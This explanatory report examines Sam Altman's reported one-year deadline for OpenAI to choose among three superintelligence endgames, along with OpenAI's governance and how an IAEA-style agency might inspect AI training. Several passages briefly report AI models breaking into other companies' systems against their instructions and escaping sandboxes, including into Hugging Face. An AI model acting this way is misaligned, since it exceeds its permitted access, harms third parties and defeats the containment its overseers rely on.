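# Sam Altman's one-year deadline for OpenAI to choose a path to superintelligence

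## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff in October 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In mid-October 2026 he described to employees three ways the race to build superintelligence could end, and said OpenAI needed to decide within the next year which one to push for. In the first, an international agency polices the companies. In the second, the leading companies merge. In the third, a single company gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others. OpenAI has not announced a choice.

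Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The companies closest to it are the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models and of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work of building better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, uses a stricter definition, in which models build more powerful successors without any human involvement. Under either definition, the first lab to achieve recursive self-improvement might pull away from its rivals for good, which is why people in the industry already argue about the end of the race.

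They could also argue for calling off the race, but Altman rejected that option in 2023. *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. It said a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Anyone who accepts this argument still has to decide under what arrangement superintelligence should arrive, and each of the three paths is one answer.

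### How the talk became public

Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati broke the story on 19 October 2026 in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. They reported that Altman spoke the previous week, so between 12 and 18 October. *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, calls the occasion an all-hands meeting.

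Everything else in print about the talk derives from that one report. The two most useful summaries are in Chinese. 龙 wrote *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and the business news site 虎嗅网 published *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, published a shorter summary in English, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). A remark of Altman's may therefore have passed through a source's memory, a reporter's paraphrase and a translation before it reached the reader. A handful of his phrases survive as English quotations, but none of them mentions the deadline.

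The Information's headline uses the word "endgame", but the article's first sentence refers to "three proposals the industry has discussed" for developing AI safely. This less dramatic wording fits what Altman seems to have been doing, which was reviewing ideas that others had already proposed. 虎嗅网 also cautions that the talk was not a formal statement of OpenAI's strategy. Still, the talk was more than a survey of ideas because Altman gave OpenAI a one-year deadline to choose a path.

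龙 reports that shortly before the talk, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into or damaged the systems of other companies, and sometimes of their own makers, even when the models "knew" that they should not. OpenAI was working intensively to put safety systems in place before its next major release. Some employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper sharing of information with outside organisations. Altman thought the industry had found too few workable ways to put a "speed limit" on AI. 新智元 reports that he said this at the meeting, while 虎嗅网 describes it as an earlier internal remark.

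### The three paths

The first path is an international organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The new body would enforce safety standards on the developers of frontier AI. Altman leaned towards this path, as he has in public since 2023, but accounts differ on how strongly. In 新智元's version, the two sources said that he seemed to favour it. The body of 龙's article says he was inclined to support it, while the summary at the top says he explicitly supported it. The weaker wording is safer because the two sources were describing their impression of his position.

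Altman called the second path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, who about ten years ago suggested an AI institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together. As Altman described it, the main labs would either merge or channel their work through a single body, and this body would supply new models to the countries that cooperate. A full merger would end OpenAI as a separate company, while a shared research body might not. 龙 records no verdict from Altman on this path. The News International says he saw it as a "high-coordination alternative" to an arms race, but the phrase seems more likely to be the newspaper's interpretation than a source's recollection.

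The third path was the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. He once used burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) as a thought experiment, but made clear that he was not proposing to do it. In Altman's version, one developer reaches recursive self-improvement first and uses the resulting economic power to deprive the others of computing capacity, or, in the phrase that made the headlines, to "melt everyone else's GPUs". The News International quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," and he explained that he had included it only for completeness.

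His rejection of the third path also has the best support outside the meeting. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". An interview with him published ten days after the leak is titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). These public statements are weak evidence, though, because no company would announce that it hoped to cut off its competitors' chips.

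Some employees heard the "Eliezer plan" as a jab at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 after a falling-out over how to build AI safely. 龙 attributes the inference to Yudkowsky's ties to some of Anthropic's central figures. The evidence for this reading is thinner than for the rest of the talk, since 新智元 attributes it to one source and the account of the first path to two. The summary above 龙's article also overstates the link, saying that Altman himself hinted at it, when the article says only that some staff took him that way. Still, the staff had some reason to think he meant Anthropic. When Altman warned on a podcast earlier in the year about a few powerful players controlling AI, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* noted a belief that he meant Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the staff were right, the third path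 was less hypothetical than Altman made it sound, and closer to a description of what he fears Anthropic might do.

### The one-year deadline

According to 龙, Altman said that OpenAI needs to decide within the coming year which path to push. 虎嗅网 is slightly inconsistent about the deadline. The body of its article says Altman thinks OpenAI *must* decide within a year, while the summary at the top says he *hopes* to settle on a direction within a year. The News International doesn't mention the deadline.

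The difference between "must" and "hopes" matters because OpenAI could let the date slide if it only hopes to decide by then. If it must decide, it presumably expects some harm from waiting too long, such as a rival's breakthrough or government rules it had no part in writing. "Must" has better support, because both Chinese articles give that reading in their main text. But both are translating the same English paragraph, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

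One year from the week of the talk is around mid-October 2027, but that date is an estimate based on a paraphrase of Altman's words. He is not known to have named a day or month, and if he said something as loose as "in the next year", he may not have had a particular date in mind.

In the Chinese accounts, OpenAI is to decide which path to push or promote (推动), and a company can push for an agency without being able to create one. OpenAI could therefore fully meet the deadline by publicly endorsing an agency and doing some lobbying, even if the agency were still many years off or never came. Likewise, OpenAI could push for a merger, but completing it would require the consent of at least one rival. Since Altman had already called the third path terrible, OpenAI was presumably choosing between the first two or backing neither, which does not appear in the accounts as a separate option.

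### The remark about losing ground

The first two paths require large-scale coordination between companies or governments. But Altman also told the staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors in the meantime.

The English and Chinese versions differ in meaning here. The News International's wording, "cannot afford to lose ground," means that OpenAI must not fall behind, whatever the cause. In 龙's version, OpenAI cannot *give way* in the competition for now, which 虎嗅网 explains as refusing to give up an advantage voluntarily while waiting for everyone else to agree.

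The Chinese reading of the remark is consistent with support for an agency, since a company can want rules for everyone and still refuse to be the only one following them. The broader English reading is harder to reconcile with the first path, because any agency with real powers would sooner or later hold up an OpenAI model while approving a competitor's. A company that could not tolerate that would stop supporting the agency once it happened. It is unclear from the published wording which reading Altman meant, and the answer affects how seriously to take his preference for the first path.

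Altman's record from the weeks before the talk somewhat favours the narrower reading. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he said in mid-September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But pausing after a specific accident is a much smaller concession than slowing down for as long as it takes governments to set up an agency, and Altman seems to have been ruling out the longer wait.

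The statement of 30 November makes the same argument in public. It proposes that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. It argues that the rules have to be shared because otherwise cautious labs would be left behind. But as Constantin points out, the statement does not say who would check that the labs comply, or what would happen to one that did not. An agency and a merger differ on these points, since an agency would inspect separate companies from outside, while a merger would bring the work into one institution. The statement is compatible with both, so it does not settle the decision that Altman told his staff was coming.

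### Later additions and open questions

Some details reported about the talk probably did not come from it. The News International says the proposed agency would conduct "pre-release audits" and independent verification at all the world's frontier labs. 龙's fuller summary of what Altman told the staff mentions only the enforcement of safety standards. 虎嗅网 describes inspections once a model reaches a certain level of capability, then says that the talk gave no clear answer on whether the agency could delay a release or enter a lab. Writers most likely filled in the outline from the 2023 post, which called for inspections and audits. Until a fuller record is available, these powers are better attributed to that post, which Altman wrote with co-authors, than to his 2026 talk.

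Whether Altman named any merger partners is also unknown. 新智元 opens with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google becoming one company, as though Altman had listed them. 虎嗅网 names the same three but asks readers to imagine the merger, and adds that neither Google nor Anthropic has agreed to one. 龙 mentions only the main AI companies.

His full wording and the criteria for choosing are missing too. The decision might depend on whether Washington and Beijing show any interest in an agency, how close some lab comes to recursive self-improvement, or simply whether a rival is willing to talk. OpenAI can influence some of these and can only wait for others, so the purpose of the year depends on which criteria it uses. There is also no report of what Altman said, if anything, about reaching October 2027 without a decision. In that case OpenAI would presumably keep competing, as it would if it had decided to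 back neither path.

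## Who would make the decision, and how binding is the deadline?

Altman can decide more or less alone what OpenAI argues for in public. He would need the consent of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, to merge the company or hand over control of it. The one-year deadline has no legal force, and only his directors and staff could hold him to it.

### The Foundation's control

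The business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company reorganised in October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the Group's ordinary equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation controls the Group because it also holds a special class of share, Class N. As long as it keeps those shares, it alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.

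The terms are on record because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the reorganisation before it went ahead. OpenAI made its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar commitments.

On paper, the Foundation's directors could overrule Altman on any of the three paths by replacing the Group's board, which employs him. But the two boards consist mostly of the same people. At the reorganisation, seven of the eight Foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both; the exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as largely deferring to Altman. In July 2026, David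 Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the US bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that checks OpenAI's conduct against its commitments, points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The nonprofit's board has used its power against Altman once, in November 2023, when its members were mostly different and it dismissed him. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who wanted to overrule him on the path to superintelligence would have to consider the same risk, unless the staff supported them.

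### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the Group must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models.

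These powers only let the committee block actions, though. It could hold back a model that Altman wanted to release to keep up with a rival, but it could not make OpenAI endorse an agency or open merger talks.

The committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, might want to try. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He can vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the Group's.

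The directors have little help of their own. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced the nonprofit's first senior hires, whose jobs were to give away money or run the organisation, and the board was still looking for an executive director. Six months later, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone on the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing the Group. So if Altman brought the directors a recommendation in 2027, they would probably have to rely on analysis from his employees. They could ask for more, because the memorandum entitles the Foundation to the Group's research and personnel free of charge where its mission reasonably requires them. If the two sides disagree about how much is enough, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

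### Whether the choice counts as a safety decision

The Group's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. On "safety and security issues", its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they weigh both. It therefore matters whether choosing an endgame is a safety and security issue. If it is, a director could not lawfully oppose an agency on the ground that it would lower the value of the shares.

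OpenAI has not said how it decides what counts as a safety matter, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the relevant contract. The three paths look like safety matters, since The Information introduced them as proposals for developing AI safely. Altman's insistence that OpenAI must not lose ground sounds more commercial, but directors could defend that on grounds of mission too. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the Group must publish and use in carrying out the mission, says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AI's effects. A board that accepted this could put competition first without mentioning shareholders, so the mission-only rule probably constrains the choice less than its wording suggests.

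### What needs whose consent

The California memorandum does not require anyone's approval for a policy position, and Altman has taken such positions repeatedly. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reported that in June 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them down when necessary. He could hire lobbyists to promote the idea immediately, subject only to any internal rules the Group's board has set for him.

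Submitting to an agency is a larger step. If governments created the agency by treaty and law, OpenAI would have to comply even if its directors disagreed. If OpenAI instead agreed voluntarily to let an outside body delay its models, the safety committee would presumably have to approve the agreement, because it oversees release decisions. The Group's board would presumably have to approve it too if it put large revenues at risk.

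For a merger, the list of consents is much longer:

- The Group's board would have to agree, and Delaware law normally gives shareholders a vote as well.
- The Foundation would have to approve in writing any sale of material assets or "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in start-up financing usually covers a merger in which the existing owners lose their majority.
- The Foundation would have to give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.
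- Competition authorities would examine the deal. Even an agreement among the labs to slow down could face antitrust challenges, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

The attorneys general have a right to notice but not a veto. But California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the deal, and it has reserved its other legal rights, so 21 days' notice would be enough time to prepare a lawsuit. The looser version of the merger option, in which the labs stay separate and channel their work through a shared institution, might avoid some of these steps because it need not change who controls the Group. However, if OpenAI transferred its most advanced models to the new institution, the Foundation could reasonably treat that as a sale of material assets.

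Handing control of OpenAI to a public body would be simpler in one respect, because the central decision would belong to about a dozen people. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether ever to give up the Class N shares. California would again be entitled to notice if the transfer amounted to a change of control.

OpenAI's Charter also commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI first. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that opposed an earlier version of the reorganisation, quotes this commitment. Taken literally, the clause could oblige OpenAI to assist Anthropic or Google, whatever Altman decides by October 2027. In practice OpenAI would judge whether a rival met the conditions, and it has said little about how it would apply them.

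### No criteria and no penalty

Altman mentioned the deadline to employees, and OpenAI has published no criteria for the choice, no interim steps and no consequence for missing the date. Regulators and shareholders have no promise to enforce. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic updated its safety roadmap on 19 October, the week after Altman's talk, with a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. That target is also self-imposed, but it is firmer because it has a calendar date and specifies a document that outsiders can look for.

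An earlier pledge suggests that OpenAI may not keep to a target that nobody enforces. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, over the next four years. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

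A second case is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI promised to update the policy before any model reached "critical" capability, the framework's highest risk level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated Astra, its next major model, as critical in cyber operations without having updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that it would write the missing safeguards, so it was keeping its promise late and under pressure from events.

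OpenAI's research targets from October 2025 are harder to score. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes two of them. By September 2026, OpenAI would have a system with the abilities of a "research intern", able to significantly speed up human research. By March 2028, it would have a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the first target, mainly because it announced no test that would distinguish an intern from a very good coding assistant. Without such a test, OpenAI could claim success and no one could refute it.

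The second target is not due until March 2028, but OpenAI has already softened it from full autonomy to a share of the research. In their June 2026 post, Altman and Pachocki wrote of an "internal belief" that by then AI "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers. They justified the change on principle, saying that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder leaves open whether the real motive was social or technical. OpenAI may have changed its mind rather than retreated, since the same post still lists building an automated AI researcher as a core goal.

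OpenAI did better with a deadline it had given to regulators. It had promised that within a year of the reorganisation a second director, besides Kolter, would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment seems to fulfil this promise about seven weeks early. His appointment fits Delaware's wording, though the California memorandum refers to a "current" director, which he was not in 2025. One case is weak evidence, and appointing a director is far easier than building an automated researcher. Still, it suggests that the deadline for choosing an endgame would be more credible if Altman had given it to someone with the power to complain.

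### Is there a real reason to decide within a year?

The best argument for taking the deadline seriously is the March 2028 target. If AI is doing much of OpenAI's research by then, progress may become too fast for governments to catch up with. An international agency would take years to negotiate and staff, and a merger of the largest AI companies wouldn't be quick either, so work on either would have to start well before 2028 to be finished in time. Altman and Pachocki themselves predicted, in the June post that The Decoder covered, that within a few years the speed of AI development would depend mainly on research that AI systems carry out. Altman may think the time is even shorter, since Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which he said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

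The argument supports urgency better than it supports this particular date. A decision in mid-October 2027 would leave about five months until March 2028, far too little time to build an agency. Someone who fully believed the timetable would want to choose now. The softer wording of June makes the date a little easier to defend, because research that people and AI do together might speed up more gradually than research without people. Altman may also expect the early years of automated research to be manageable under national rules. The Information noted that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing superintelligence developers when he spoke, and OpenAI might sensibly wait to see how that works.

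One argument that the deadline is only talk is that OpenAI may have already published its answer, the agency option. Altman has supported an international agency since 2023, and in June 2026, four months before he told staff that the company still had to choose, he called for one with the power to slow development. He also spoke to staff less than three weeks after the dismissal of three safety employees became public. An assurance that the leadership was thinking hard about the endgame would have been useful to him then even if no decision followed, though there is no direct evidence that this was his motive.

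The one-year deadline looks more like Altman's estimate of how long OpenAI can leave the question open than a commitment to answer it. The reason for hurrying is serious, and he seems to believe it. But OpenAI has let firmer promises slip, and it could satisfy the wording of this one by endorsing an agency again, giving up almost nothing. A decision that required some sacrifice would be more informative, such as agreeing, before its rivals do, to let an outside body delay its models.

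### Pressure from staff

The employees who heard Altman announce the deadline are the people best placed to press him for such a decision. Three episodes in 2026 are relevant to how much influence they have, although none was a dispute about the three paths.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories came from across the industry, and they directed their request at the government, not at OpenAI. The letter shows that many people in the industry want international coordination, which the agency option would need. But developing tools for a slowdown is a smaller step than giving an agency the authority to order one.

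The second episode was about political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Brockman then told staff he had no plans to give the second half, and Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with the reversal. Yildirim attributes it to an intense backlash more generally, so pressure from staff may not have been the only cause.

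*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that, before Brockman's reversal, employees' political donations had diverged from their leaders' and lined up with those of OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic. The reversal is the best evidence that staff can influence the endgame decision, because it concerned political advocacy, where OpenAI's leaders need the least formal consent. If OpenAI had endorsed an agency while its president paid to defeat supporters of regulation, it would have had trouble convincing its own employees.

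The third episode suggests the opposite. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

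Their accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, and he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang says the reason in her case was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The public evidence does not show who is right, and it does not support the claim that OpenAI fired the three for opposing its strategy.

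The three wrote that their abrupt dismissal was making current employees "afraid to speak" up, and it may have that effect no matter who is right. Such fear would weaken the pressure that worked on Brockman. It could also make the deadline harder to check, because the public knows of it only through two people who described a private meeting to reporters. If such people keep quiet in October 2027, OpenAI could let the date pass without anyone outside noticing.

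## What would backing an international agency commit OpenAI to?

An endorsement alone would commit OpenAI to almost nothing, since Altman has already called for an agency several times. But a working agency would send inspectors into OpenAI's data centres, require the company to disclose large training runs in advance, and sometimes stop a run over the company's objections. OpenAI's leaders have asked for parts of this since 2023, but none of their main proposals specifies a halt that OpenAI could not veto.

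### What OpenAI has asked for since 2023

The oldest proposal, from May 2023, is still the most detailed. In it, Altman and two colleagues called for an international authority over every AI project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect and audit these projects, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely developers could deploy their systems, and set the level of security those systems needed. The three thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say.

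They did not say where the threshold should lie, which countries would belong, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The powers they listed cover deployment and security but not training. They came closer to proposing a slowdown elsewhere in the post, where they suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, with the new organisation backing the cap.

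In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A month later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The authority proposed in 2023 could inspect labs but had no stated power to stop their training. Altman and Pachocki didn't mention inspections, audits or any other way to check that labs had slowed down. They also didn't mention a threshold or say who would judge when a slowdown was needed.

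Altman offered a third version in the Financial Times in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Those that broke the rules would presumably lose access to the technology, which gives them a reason to comply.

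On 23 September, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted incidents reported quickly and shared through secure channels. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control of it. However, press accounts of the speech mention no proposal for an inspectorate or for anyone with the power to refuse a company permission to train.

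Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar promise. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace.

Over three years, OpenAI's proposals have become clearer about China and about slowing down, and vaguer about inspection. This may be because Altman now has to persuade a US administration that dislikes global regulation and would more readily accept a forum that sets standards than foreign inspectors. OpenAI's plan for American law is similarly cautious. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. But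 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the evaluator in that plan cannot block a deployment, and contrasts the plan with a framework under which the government can. OpenAI may believe that a purely national veto would only help foreign rivals. Even so, it has not offered its own government the power to block deployments, which an international agency would need.

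### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's main inspections rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and each signs an agreement that lets the agency check. The process has four steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it, and keeps accounts of what moves in and out.
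2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They are trying to notice in time if a country diverts roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Many countries have also agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice.
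3. If something is wrong, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 countries. The board decides whether the country has broken its agreement.
4. The board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The IAEA cannot order a plant to shut at any point in this sequence. Its board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported the case to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An agency that could slow AI development "when needed" would therefore have to be stronger than the IAEA, the agency Altman wants to copy.

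### The same steps applied to AI

For AI, the declaration would state where large clusters of chips are, who owns them and who is using them. Developers would also declare each training run above the threshold, including its planned size and the safety tests they intended to run. OpenAI would probably report to the US government, which would report to the agency, because the IAEA deals with governments.

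Inspectors could clear some sites just by counting chips. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs have used for training, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. A thousand of them running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold, so an inspector could clear a site of that size without seeing what the chips were doing. Thirty thousand chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the threshold in a little over three months, so at a site that large the inspector would have to know what was running.

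Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record. They could re-run short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. The scheme also requires someone to track chips from the factory onwards, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about.

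A more recent paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), described six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. The paper concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these methods, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. If OpenAI wanted an agency soon, it would have to accept one that relied heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in September, which would make this an awkward subject whatever the reason for the dismissals.

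The board's task would be harder than in the nuclear case because missing plutonium can be measured by weight, whereas experts disagree about what counts as "adequate safeguards". A limit on how much computing a developer may use would give the board something to measure, but that amount would be only loosely related to what people fear about the model.

Then someone has to order the halt. If the Security Council had that power, the United States and China, home to most of the frontier labs, could each veto action against their own companies. A board that decided by majority vote would avoid the veto, but both countries would have to give other countries power over some of their most valuable firms. Alternatively, national regulators could act on the board's findings. This seems the most likely arrangement, and it would give the US government the final say over OpenAI.

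### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear material is hard to make and cannot be copied, but a trained AI model is a file that a thief or a careless employee can copy within hours to a place inspectors cannot reach. An agency for AI would have to prevent dangerous models from being created or getting out, because it could not count the copies afterwards.

A threshold based on computing power would also go out of date. If the cost of building a given system falls every year, as Altman and colleagues argued in 2023, a fixed limit would let through more capable models each year. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to inspect more and more companies. The chips used to answer customers' questions can also run AI agents that do AI research, so a lab could move towards recursive self-improvement without a conspicuously large training run. Inspectors who looked only for such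 runs would miss it.

The most serious difference is who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places its full inspections on countries that renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, open only some civilian sites, and do so voluntarily. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the countries furthest ahead. That would make it closer to the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their missiles, which depended on each side wanting limits on the other.

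### Could anyone build it in time?

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency on 8 December 1953, and its statute took effect on 29 July 1957, almost three years and eight months later. If OpenAI chose the agency option in mid-October 2027, and governments began work that day and moved at the same speed, the AI agency would exist by around June 2031. Altman and Pachocki think AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, more than three years earlier.

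Even this comparison is generous. The IAEA's inspection powers were much weaker in 1957 than they later became, because the treaty behind its full inspections did not come into force until 1970. Eisenhower was also a head of government proposing something his own government would negotiate, while Altman can only ask governments to act.

China has shown that some kinds of organisation can be set up faster. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's description mentions no inspections. Binding limits have been harder to agree on. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked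 governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. Governments had still not agreed four months before that deadline, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

One year is therefore enough time for OpenAI to choose a policy, and perhaps for willing governments to sign a forum's charter, but far too little to build a body that could inspect training runs in both California and China. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, governments would need either to negotiate much faster than they did for the IAEA or to make a temporary arrangement, such as a direct agreement between the United States and China.

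### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US government opposes the agency option, at least in public. The day before Altman spoke to the Security Council, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was well ahead of China and would stay there.

But his administration was already talking to China about AI risk. Roytburg (2026) reported that week in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. At their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and to a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or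 what each side would tell the other. The channel might help contain an accident, but it gives neither country a right to look inside the other's labs.

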